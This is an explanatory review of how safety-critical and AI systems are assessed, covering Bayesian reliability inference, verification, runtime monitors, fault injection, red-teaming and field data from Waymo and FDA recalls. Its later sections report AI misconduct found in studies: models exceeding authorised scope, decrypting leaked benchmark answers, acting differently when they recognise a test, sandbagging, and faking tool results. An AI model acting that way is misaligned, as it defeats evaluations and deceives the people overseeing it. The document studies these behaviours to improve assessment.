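An assessor usually has some evidence about a system before testing it. The maker may have built similar systems that worked, or engineers may have verified part of the design. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with test results. The assessor assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, then shifts them towards the rates that best explain the results. The result is a probability that the system meets its target. Many people wrongly interpret the 95% in the classical test as this probability.

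Standard Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state a probability for every possible failure rate. When the data contain few or no failures, the conclusion can depend heavily on details of those probabilities that nobody had grounds for. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, the assessor states only what the evidence can justify, for example 75% confidence that the miss rate is no worse than 1 in 10,000. The method then reports the least favourable result among all the sets of beliefs consistent with this statement.

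For a run of n successes, the answer has a simple form. Let b be the rate in the claim, g the stricter rate that the engineers aimed for, and θ the prior confidence that they achieved it. The lowest justified confidence in the claim is

θ(1 − g)^n ÷ [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

In this worst case, a good system only just meets g and a bad system is only just worse than b, so they are as hard as possible to tell apart. The table gives the run needed to reach 95% when g is ten times stricter than b.

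| Prior confidence that the system meets the stricter rate | Successes needed for under 1 miss in 1,000 | Failure-free hours needed for under 1 failure in a billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 | 3.3 billion |
| 75% | 2,050 | 2.1 billion |
| 90% | 830 | 0.8 billion |

Good prior evidence greatly reduces the testing needed for the weld claim. It barely helps with the aviation target, which still requires about 95,000 years of flying even with 90% prior confidence. The 1993 limits therefore still hold for the most demanding claims despite this reply, but they are much weaker for modest ones.

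The 90% also needs evidence. If a maker's method has succeeded n times out of n and the assessor knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of another success at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Eight earlier successes would justify 90%, but only if each of those eight systems was shown to have met the stricter target and the new system resembles them. These conditions seem hard to meet for a new kind of neural network.

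A single failure adds an especially large amount of testing under this method. If the assessor in the 75% row is also sure that no such model could have a miss rate below 1 in a million, one miss raises the required run from 2,050 cracks to about 8,760, according to the more general formula of Zhao and colleagues. The increase is this large because the assessor's prior confidence might have rested on the model being nearly perfect, and a nearly perfect model would hardly ever have produced that miss.

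A long run of tests without a failure can eventually reduce confidence in a system. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests*, Salako and Zhao modelled assessors who suspected, with 5% probability, that successes cluster. As the run grew, the assessors' worst-case confidence rose, peaked and then fell towards zero, because it became more plausible that the tests were too easy or that the oracle was missing failures. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that confidence does not collapse in this way when the software could be entirely free of faults, as a simple reactor protection system might be. They do not expect the machine-learning software in a self-driving car to be fault-free. An assessor of such software should therefore investigate a long perfect run instead of just extending it.

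Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, also describe conservatism as "relative, not absolute". The beliefs that give the worst result for one claim may not give the worst result for another, and the method does not protect against prior confidence that was too high.

### A proposal to certify AI by sampling

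Sampling could also let regulators set a numerical pass mark for safety. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) point out that the EU's AI Act and similar frameworks require evidence of acceptable risk but don't define it numerically. They propose that a public authority first set the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions in which it applies, such as given amounts of glare or sensor noise. The developer would then have to show that the system stays under the limit.

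The second stage uses an existing tool called RoMA. It takes an image that the network classifies correctly and makes many randomly altered copies. For each copy, it records the highest score the network gives to any wrong answer. If those scores follow a bell curve, or do so after a mathematical transformation, the tool uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer's score would cross a set threshold. An extension, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

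The approach is attractive because it needs no access to the network's internals, an outsider can repeat the test, and it makes the value judgement about acceptable risk explicit. On small networks for avoiding mid-air collisions, RoMA's estimates came within one percentage point of exact calculations and took under 16 minutes instead of hours.

The proposal is less convincing at the level of safety its example calls for. Levy and Perl describe an emergency braking system with a limit of one failure per billion hours, but report no test results for it and no sample size. They say that a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the size in advance. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, it comes to

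ln(100) ÷ [2 × (10⁻⁹)²] ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images

That would take 73 years at a billion images a second. RoMA can produce tiny probabilities from far fewer samples, but only by assuming that the bell curve holds far beyond the data. A one-in-a-billion event lies six standard deviations from the average, where a sample of a few thousand has no points. An error of one percentage point is ten million times larger than a one-in-a-billion limit.

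Levy and Perl also acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. They cite a 2025 study by Levy, Ashrov and Katz, which applied RoMA to language models and changed random characters in the input text. The scores often failed the test for a bell curve, which voids the formal guarantee, although the estimates remained close. They also say the certificate does not cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the agreed range, and any material update requires a new certificate. The scheme could still give a regulator more useful evidence than a description of the developer's procedures when the limit is about 1 in 100 and the disturbances are well defined.

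### Proving properties of a neural network

Formal verification proves how a network behaves for every input in a given range, instead of testing a sample. For example, a toy network takes two brightness readings, x and y, calculates a score of 2 × max(0, x − y) + 1, and flags a crack if the score exceeds 1.5. If x is between 0.6 and 0.7 and y is between 0.2 and 0.3, then x − y is between 0.3 and 0.5, and the score is between 1.6 and 2. The network will therefore flag a crack for every pair of readings in those ranges. Testing individual pairs could not establish this, because there are infinitely many of them.

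Many real networks are built from units with the same max(0, …) step. When the input to a unit could be either positive or negative, an exact solver may have to examine both cases, so 50 such units can create about a quadrillion combinations. Solvers rule out many of these early, but the worst case remains very slow. Levy and Perl put the practical limit of exact methods at a few thousand neurons. A related method that counts exactly how many inputs cause errors worked on the 300-neuron collision-avoidance networks but reached its 24-hour time limit on slightly larger ones. Other tools calculate safe outer bounds on a network's output, as in the toy example. They can handle larger networks, but their bounds may be too loose to settle the question.

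Besides size, another obstacle is specifying the right property to prove. A typical property for an image network is that its answer stays the same for every image within a small distance of a given one, for example when no pixel changes by more than 1%. If the network missed a crack in the original scan, or picked the wrong one of two parallel runways, the proof shows that it will make the same mistake on every image within that distance. The property that matters for safety is closer to "the model flags every image of a dangerous crack", but nobody knows how to define the set of all such images mathematically.

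Proofs come closer to establishing safety when the inputs are few and have a physical meaning. A collision-avoidance network works from quantities such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so engineers can state directly which advice it must never give in a given situation. Even then, a proof applies only to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993. It will not reveal that a sensor reports the wrong distance. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

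### Runtime monitors and shared failures

If neither testing nor proof can show that the network's failure rate is very low, engineers can add a runtime monitor, as Bloomfield and Rushby propose. This separate component checks the system as it runs and switches to a safe fallback when the system crosses set limits. It suits tasks where checking an answer is simpler than producing it.

Suppose the runway network gives a dangerously wrong position once in 1,000 approaches, and the monitor misses 1 in 100 of these errors. If the two fail independently, a dangerous error gets through in

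1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000 approaches

Now suppose that a tenth of the network's errors come from something that also blinds the monitor, such as haze when both use the same camera. The rate becomes

1/1,000 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 1 in 9,200 approaches

The system is almost eleven times worse than the simple multiplication indicated. Making the monitor ten times better at catching the remaining errors improves the figure only to about 1 in 9,900, while halving the share of common failures improves it to about 1 in 16,800. Money is therefore better spent giving the monitor a different source of information, such as satellite positioning, though an error in a shared airport map could still cause errors in both.

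Experiments with conventional software show that this is a practical concern. Butler and Finelli describe a study in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, nevertheless find clear evidence that using different versions brings some gain in reliability over a single one, though the gain is difficult to quantify in a particular case.

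The rule of three still applies when testing the pair. To show that fewer than 1 in 100 of the network's errors escape the monitor, an assessor needs about 300 errors, all of them caught. At one error per 1,000 approaches, that takes about 300,000 approaches, the same number needed to show that the whole system fails less than once in 100,000 approaches. Engineers can provoke errors on purpose to save time, but they have to provoke the kinds that will occur in service. Otherwise the case for the monitor has to come from analysis of its design, which is a strong reason to keep the monitor simple.

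A monitor can also raise too many false alarms. If it raises one on 1% of good approaches, it will stop 99 dangerous errors in 100,000 approaches but also interrupt about 1,000 good ones.

Assessors therefore need separate counts of false alarms and missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, illustrate this with a self-driving car's monitor that made 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two misses. A coarser log would record only the total of four errors. They found that assessors who try to interpret such a log cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Even with a detailed log, when a monitor makes the car brake and nothing happens, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if the car had not braked.

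## Controlled tests as evidence

In a controlled test, testers choose the conditions and can change one at a time. If a runway detector does worse on the same images after testers add haze, the haze is responsible. In service, many conditions change together, so their effects are much harder to separate. However, a controlled test covers only the conditions someone thought to include.

### What testers vary and what counts as a pass

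| Test | What testers vary | What they measure | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen data from new sites | Hospital, equipment, patients | Misses and false alarms at each site | Every site meets the required rates |
| Corrupted or shifted inputs | Type and severity of haze, blur or sensor noise | Accuracy at each severity | Accuracy stays above a floor in the worst conditions the claim covers |
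| Adversarial inputs | Small changes chosen to cause an error | Share of inputs on which an attack works | The share is below a limit for an attacker of stated strength |
| Simulated scenarios | Weather, layout, timing of events | Breaches of safety limits, such as distance off the centreline | Breaches are no more frequent than the claim allows |
| Red-teaming | Anything the agreed rules permit | Successful attacks, their severity and the effort they took | No serious attack works within the agreed effort |
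| Capability evaluation | Dangerous tasks, and the tools and help the model gets | How much of each task the model completes | The model stays below a set danger threshold |
| Safeguard evaluation | Harmful requests, disguised versions and similar harmless ones | Harmful requests answered and harmless ones refused | Both rates are below set limits |

An average can hide poor performance at one hospital, just as it can hide a high miss rate on rough welds, so testers should report results for each site separately. Results from two hospitals are also weak evidence of how a system will perform at a third, however many images each one supplies.

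Testers usually increase the corruption of inputs in steps to see whether accuracy declines gradually or collapses. In the thickest haze, nobody could find the runway and the network should give no answer, so testers should count refusals separately from errors. Computer-generated haze may also differ from real haze in ways that affect the network.

For adversarial inputs, the usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model gets right under every change up to a given size. Testers cannot try every change, so they use a program to search for one that causes an error. If the program finds none, a better search still might, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the true one. A developer can therefore raise its score by testing its model with weak attacks. An assessor should run separate attacks, or at least examine how thorough the developer's were.

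In a simulator, testers can stage dangerous events without endangering anyone, but the number of possible scenarios grows quickly with each condition they vary. Ten conditions with five settings each give 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, scenarios. A few dozen well-chosen runs can cover every pair of settings. Those runs would include sun glare with a parallel runway, but could miss a failure that occurs only when there is also a crosswind.

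A successful red-team attack proves that a weakness exists. When attackers fail, the value of the result depends on their skill, time and access. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one language model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable, where a jailbreak is a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Like the conclusion of a limited assurance engagement, this finding covers only what came to light.

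In a capability evaluation, a low score is the reassuring result. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Testers will underestimate a model if they give it poor tools or too little time, or if it underperforms on purpose.

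Safeguards can be too strict as well as too weak. Fable 5.1's protections against hacking wrongly block fewer requests than its predecessor's did at launch, but they still trigger more often than those of another Claude model, Opus 5. Anthropic accepted this in return for a wider safety margin. A test matters more when failing it has consequences. OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block internal use of models such as GPT-6 Astra.

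### Measuring resilience

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. As Bloomfield and Rushby explain, a fault such as a bug or broken sensor puts the system into an incorrect internal state, called an error. If the system then departs from its expected behaviour, it has failed. A fault-tolerant system corrects the error before the system fails. Three measurements help assess how resilient a system is when a fault affects its service.

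Time to detect is the time from the start of a fault until the system or its operators recognise it. Retained performance is the share of normal performance that remains while the fault lasts. Time to recover is the time from the start of the fault until normal service returns.

Suppose a system handles 100 cases an hour and normally gets 95 right. A fault cuts this to 60. Operators notice after two hours and switch to a fallback that gets 85 right, then finish the repair four hours later. The number of correct results lost is

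(95 − 60) × 2 + (95 − 85) × 4 = 110

Six normal hours would have produced 570 correct results, so the fault cost 19% of them. The system retained 63% of its normal performance before the switch and 89% after it. If an alarm had revealed the fault after half an hour, and the whole episode had still lasted six hours, the loss would have been

(95 − 60) × 0.5 + (95 − 85) × 5.5 = 72.5

or 13%. In this example, each hour of earlier detection saves 25 correct results, while each hour of earlier repair saves only 10. But an oversensitive alarm is expensive too. One false alarm that leaves the fallback running for four hours loses 40 correct results, which is more than the faster detection saved.

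The percentage counts missing and wrong answers as equal losses. During the two unnoticed hours, the system gives 80 wrong answers that nobody has a particular reason to doubt. If it had shut down for those two hours instead, it would have lost 190 correct results but given no wrong ones. A hospital could reasonably prefer the shutdown, so testers should report wrong outputs separately.

### Fault injection

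Most tests of AI agents reveal little about resilience. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) examined eight common agent benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule). None controls the type of fault, how long it lasts and whether the agent has another way to finish the task. Fault injection fills this gap by introducing faults on purpose.

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tested agents that use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting language models to software. They placed a program between each agent and its tools that could alter, delay or block the tools' replies. To choose realistic faults, they collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public tool projects and classified the reported failures. Permanent failures recurred until someone repaired them, transient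 ones cleared up without help, and intermittent ones came and went in bursts.

The experiment used 25 tasks, three kinds of agent software and two open-weight models, one with 20 billion parameters and one with 120 billion. The team ran each combination three times under each of three conditions: without the extra program, with the program passing replies through unchanged, and with faults. There were 1,350 runs in total.

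Faults reduced the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Agents still finished 88% to 97% of their runs, depending on the model and software, compared with 95% to 100% when the program passed replies through unchanged. An operator who watched only for crashes would therefore have noticed very little. The larger model was no more resilient than the smaller one and finished slightly fewer runs.

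The 60% drop was measured under what the team calls a stress profile, so it does not estimate losses in ordinary service. Permanent faults made up about 91% of the profile, partly because people are more likely to report a lasting problem than a brief one. The scores also came from a language model. The finding about size covers only two models from one family, so it may not apply to stronger ones.

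*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) scores noticing, replanning, recovery and repeated calls separately, because a single score does not distinguish an agent that never noticed a fault from one that noticed but had no way round it. It measures recovery against the same model's result without a fault, and uses two fault-free runs to allow for ordinary variation.

*SSCBench* (2026) argues that what an agent could have known also matters. Suppose a calendar tool wrongly reports that it has moved a meeting. The agent may see the true time when it next lists the day's events, or only after it has emailed everyone, or never. Testers who ignore these differences could blame the agent for missing an error it had no way to detect.

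In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) recorded agents working with real tools, then reran the tasks with one of 12 types of fault added. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. Silent faults seem to be the main difficulty, because agents that failed usually carried on confidently with incorrect tool outputs instead of crashing. Developers can also replay a task to test a fix against exactly the same fault, though passing does not show that the fix works on other faults.

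### Drills and threat-led tests

A loss-of-service drill tests the people around a system as well as the software. A hospital might switch off its X-ray model for an afternoon and record how long staff take to notice, how fast the queue grows and when manual sorting catches up. Managers should decide beforehand how long an interruption is acceptable. If staff know about the drill in advance, they will notice the outage faster than they would a real one. An unannounced drill is more realistic but riskier, so the hospital would need extra radiologists on hand.

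Finance has a well-developed method for testing resilience to deliberate attack. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms that regulators select to undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. Specialists study who might plausibly attack the firm and how. Testers then imitate those methods against its live systems, and only a small group inside the firm knows about the test. Afterwards, the testers and the firm's defenders review the test together, and the firm plans how to fix the weaknesses.

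The useful measurements are how far the testers got, when the defenders noticed and how long they took to respond. These tests have no simple pass mark, because testers who find nothing may not have tried hard enough. If a bank used an AI agent to process customers' documents, testers could hide instructions in a document and see whether the agent followed them and whether anyone noticed. The result might soon be out of date, because the bank could replace the model several times before the next test.

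### Benchmark validity and narrow scenarios

A benchmark has construct validity when its score is good evidence of the quality it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and recorded what each was meant to measure, which tasks it used and how it scored the answers.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% had uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results, so readers of the rest could easily mistake chance for a difference between models. About 53% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what they claimed. Most defined the quality they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness".

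These figures describe what researchers reported in papers published up to 2024. A benchmark without published validity evidence may still be good. Agreement between reviewers was also only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance). Even so, an assessor who receives a high "harmlessness" score should read the test questions before accepting the label.

A test can also be sound but too narrow for the claim. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so the results would not predict how well a model handles large ones. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of its own capability index.

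Developers often add a test after something goes wrong. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. This result is encouraging for one kind of misbehaviour, but it is weaker evidence about the next incident, which may look quite different.

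Developers can broaden tests by defining the range of real tasks, sampling from it at random, and adding dangerous cases from the hazard analysis. Like hazard analysis, this is harder for a general-purpose model than for a weld model.

### Leaked test items

If a model has seen the answers, its score overstates its ability. Let a be its true accuracy and c the share of items that have leaked, and suppose it gets every leaked item right. Its expected score is

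c + (1 − c) × a

With 30% of the items leaked, a model with a true accuracy of 70% would score 79%.

Test answers can leak to a model through its training data or through web access during the test. BrowseComp measures how well models find obscure information on the web. According to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), answers to such tests spread through academic papers, blog posts and discussions on code-sharing sites, where a model can find them while searching. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted the answers.

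Newer test items can reduce contamination, where a model has seen the answers in training. After GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks on known software flaws, OpenAI was concerned about contamination and built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so leaked answers probably don't explain most of its advantage. But 20 items give only a rough estimate, and future models may train on reports of the same flaws.

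Test data stays secret for longer if a company or a public body holds it back, but running the test on a developer's servers can expose the questions. Test authors can also put a distinctive string of characters in their files so that developers can filter those files out of training data, though this fails when someone copies a question without the string. Testers can also reword questions or change the numbers in them. A sharp fall in the score then suggests that the model memorised the originals, provided the new questions are no harder.

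### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of 413 tests from records of 333 real conversations. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The study did not measure whether models raise the question without being asked or act on the answer.

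Current system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, treat models' awareness of being tested as a limitation. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 describes rates of evaluation awareness as significant and says the model does not always express this awareness. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra also discusses how evaluation awareness limits the results of alignment tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognise tests.

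Some models behave better when they recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that its author calls tentative. When told that its task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

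But tests can also make a model look less safe than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's real purpose and telling it a false one shifted results substantially in opposite directions. A model may therefore do worse in a test because it misjudges what the testers want.

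An assessor cannot correct for test awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that test awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit records, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gives little or no estimate of how much behaviour changed or in which direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Declining seems more useful to readers than publishing a favourable score with a warning in the small print.

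One countermeasure is to build tests from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. A new model then wrote the next reply, and another model graded it. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated ones and 5.4% of the real ones as tests. For traditional tests the figure was 98.9% to 100%, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

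The method also produced useful forecasts. When the frequency of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better overall than assuming nothing would change. The largest error was in predicting how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but later found 35.2, mainly because the simulated environment did not match the real one.

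Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate the tools, and gave it the original records, a copy of the code from that time, past tool replies and read-only network access. When another model was asked to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked these materials. An outside assessor would rarely have them. The team's forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 when they used an older public collection of conversations, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. Ordinary conversations also contain few of the rare, dangerous situations that traditional tests create on purpose.

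Researchers can also intervene inside the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to act differently during tests, then adjusted its internal signals until it behaved as it did with real users. This requires access to the model's internals, which most outsiders lack. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research warned that attempts to remove a model's awareness of being tested may only make that awareness less visible.

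Assessors without that access can still run each task with and without a statement of its purpose, and report the difference alongside the score. A large difference is a good reason to distrust the result, but a small one is only mildly reassuring because the model may have recognised the test both times.

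## Records of AI systems in service

After release, assessors can see how a system performs in real conditions, with no test for the model to detect. But nobody controls those conditions, and people often don't know whether the system's answers were right.

### Monitoring without the right answers

How quickly an operator can find out whether a model was right depends on the job. A hospital where a radiologist reads every X-ray can compare the model's flags with the radiologist's findings within hours. At a plant where inspectors open only the areas that the weld model flags, a missed crack may go unnoticed until the next inspection, or may never be found.

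The plant could ask an expert to read a random sample of the unflagged scans. If one in 1,000 of them shows a crack, an expert who reads 500 has a 61% chance of finding none. Sampling more heavily from scans that the model almost flagged makes the search more efficient, and analysts can weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They will still find few of the cracks that the model confidently missed.

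Outcomes can also mislead when people act on a model's output. Suppose a model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors prevent it with early antibiotics. The prediction will look like a false alarm in the hospital's records, so the model can appear less accurate as it helps doctors prevent more cases.

Engineers without outcome data can still look for drift, a change over time in the incoming data or the model's answers. If the X-ray model normally flags 100 of 2,000 images a week, chance alone should move that number by 30 or more in only about one week in 400. A team that tracks 100 separate measures at that false-alarm rate should still expect a false alarm about every four weeks. Even an alarm that isn't due to chance doesn't show that accuracy has changed, since flags might rise only because an icy weekend injured more people. Accuracy could also fall without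 changing the weekly total, if false flags replaced correct ones.

A staged rollout limits the harm from faults that earlier tests missed. The hospital might first run the model in "shadow mode", recording its answers without showing them to staff, then use it in one department before extending it to the rest. But small stages catch only common faults. A fault that affects 1 use in 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a first stage of 1,000 uses.

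Periodic reassessment can reveal slow changes that never trigger an alarm. A new scanner or model version should also prompt a reassessment, although makers of medical AI can agree some updates with regulators in advance.

Incident reports supply details that monitoring statistics lack. Near misses, such as a radiologist catching a collapsed lung that the model missed, happen more often than injuries and can expose the same weakness sooner. But the number of reports depends on the rules, how willing people are to report and how much they use the system. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 537 relevant US reports about automated vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Meanwhile, Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless taxis, passed 100 million total miles in July 2025 and 200 million the following February. So the rise in reports doesn't establish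 that the cars became more dangerous.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so its crash rates can be compared with those of human drivers. The latest peer-reviewed comparison appears to be Waymo's own, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and divides crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

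The Waymo crash data come from reports that operators must file with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. For the human benchmark, the researchers used police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties, giving more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. They counted crashed vehicles for both Waymo and the benchmark. The average police-reported crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with the number of human crashes would make Waymo's crash rate look almost twice as high as it should relative to the benchmark.

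Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. The table gives some of the results. The 95% intervals come from a standard calculation for rare events that treats the human benchmark as exact.

| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo crashes | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
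| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97%) |
| Injury in a front-to-rear crash | 169 | 88 | 48% (36–58%) |

These reductions are too large to be due to chance, but the intervals don't account for other uncertainties. Waymo adjusts the injury benchmark for the 32% of injury crashes that it assumes are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those rows could understate the benefit.

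The effect on deaths alone is uncertain because Waymo has not driven enough miles to test fatal crashes separately. It also has too few freeway miles for a comparison, and its cities get little or no snow. There were fewer airbag deployments in head-on crashes than expected (9 against 13), but the difference was not statistically significant.

The human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. Comparing Waymo with it can show whether replacing today's average driving would prevent crashes, but not whether Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car. An insurance study that Waymo cites partly addresses this by including a comparison with newer cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

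Driverless taxis may also injure fewer people partly because some are empty when they crash. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 28% of the driverless crashes in one comparison injured someone, against 66% of human crashes. The figure was 44% for crashes in which the driverless car was carrying someone, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag deployments fell about as much as injuries did. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain most of the benefit, though they could still exaggerate the reduction in injuries.

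Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. Driverless-car companies report minor scrapes that most people would not report to the police, so the team read the crash descriptions and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported. Of 736 crashes, 22% qualified, including 64 in Waymo's driverless operation over about 50 million miles. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below the human rate, with a range of roughly 60% to 76% when allowing for chance alone.

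The overall benefit seems much better established than the benefit in any one city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate 76% below the human one in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco and 4% above it in Austin. The Austin figure is based on only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag, and at the average human rate a driver would have about two such crashes in that distance. For San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, its largest reduction in any city. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and kinds of crash, and Waymo weights its benchmark by location.

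IIHS did its study without Waymo's money but used Waymo's mileage figures. Its researchers also share some ideas about method with Waymo's. Teoh and Kidd of IIHS wrote the *RAVE Checklist* (2025), a guide to studies of this kind, with Scanlon, a co-author of Waymo's peer-reviewed comparison. Neither study shows how safe other companies' cars are, because operators have to report crashes but not miles.

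### Recalls of medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears nearly all AI medical devices through its 510(k) route. A maker has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one, but does not have to test it prospectively on people. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found that makers had reported clinical performance studies for about half of the devices at authorisation. Only 2% of those studies were randomised trials.

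Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recall events affecting 60 devices. They counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as an event, so one problem could produce several. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the events, and delays or loss of function caused 44. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall compared with devices that had it (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, year and medical specialty.

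A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), makes the link between missing validation and recalls look less certain. Makers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices it followed, after a median of 458 days. The raw figures resemble Lee's, with recalls of 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment for more than 20 other factors, devices whose records lacked information about such studies had 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with a study. The 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also consistent with no difference.

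The study may have adjusted for too much. Some of the factors it adjusted for were problems reported after release, such as unexpected outputs. If poor validation leads to those problems and the problems lead to recalls, adjusting for them removes part of the effect the study was meant to measure. The study also recorded whether anyone had reported a problem, but not whether the report came before the recall.

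Some of these recalls may have little to do with AI. Ren and colleagues found that makers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of standalone software. The most common problems reported for recalled devices concerned how people used them.

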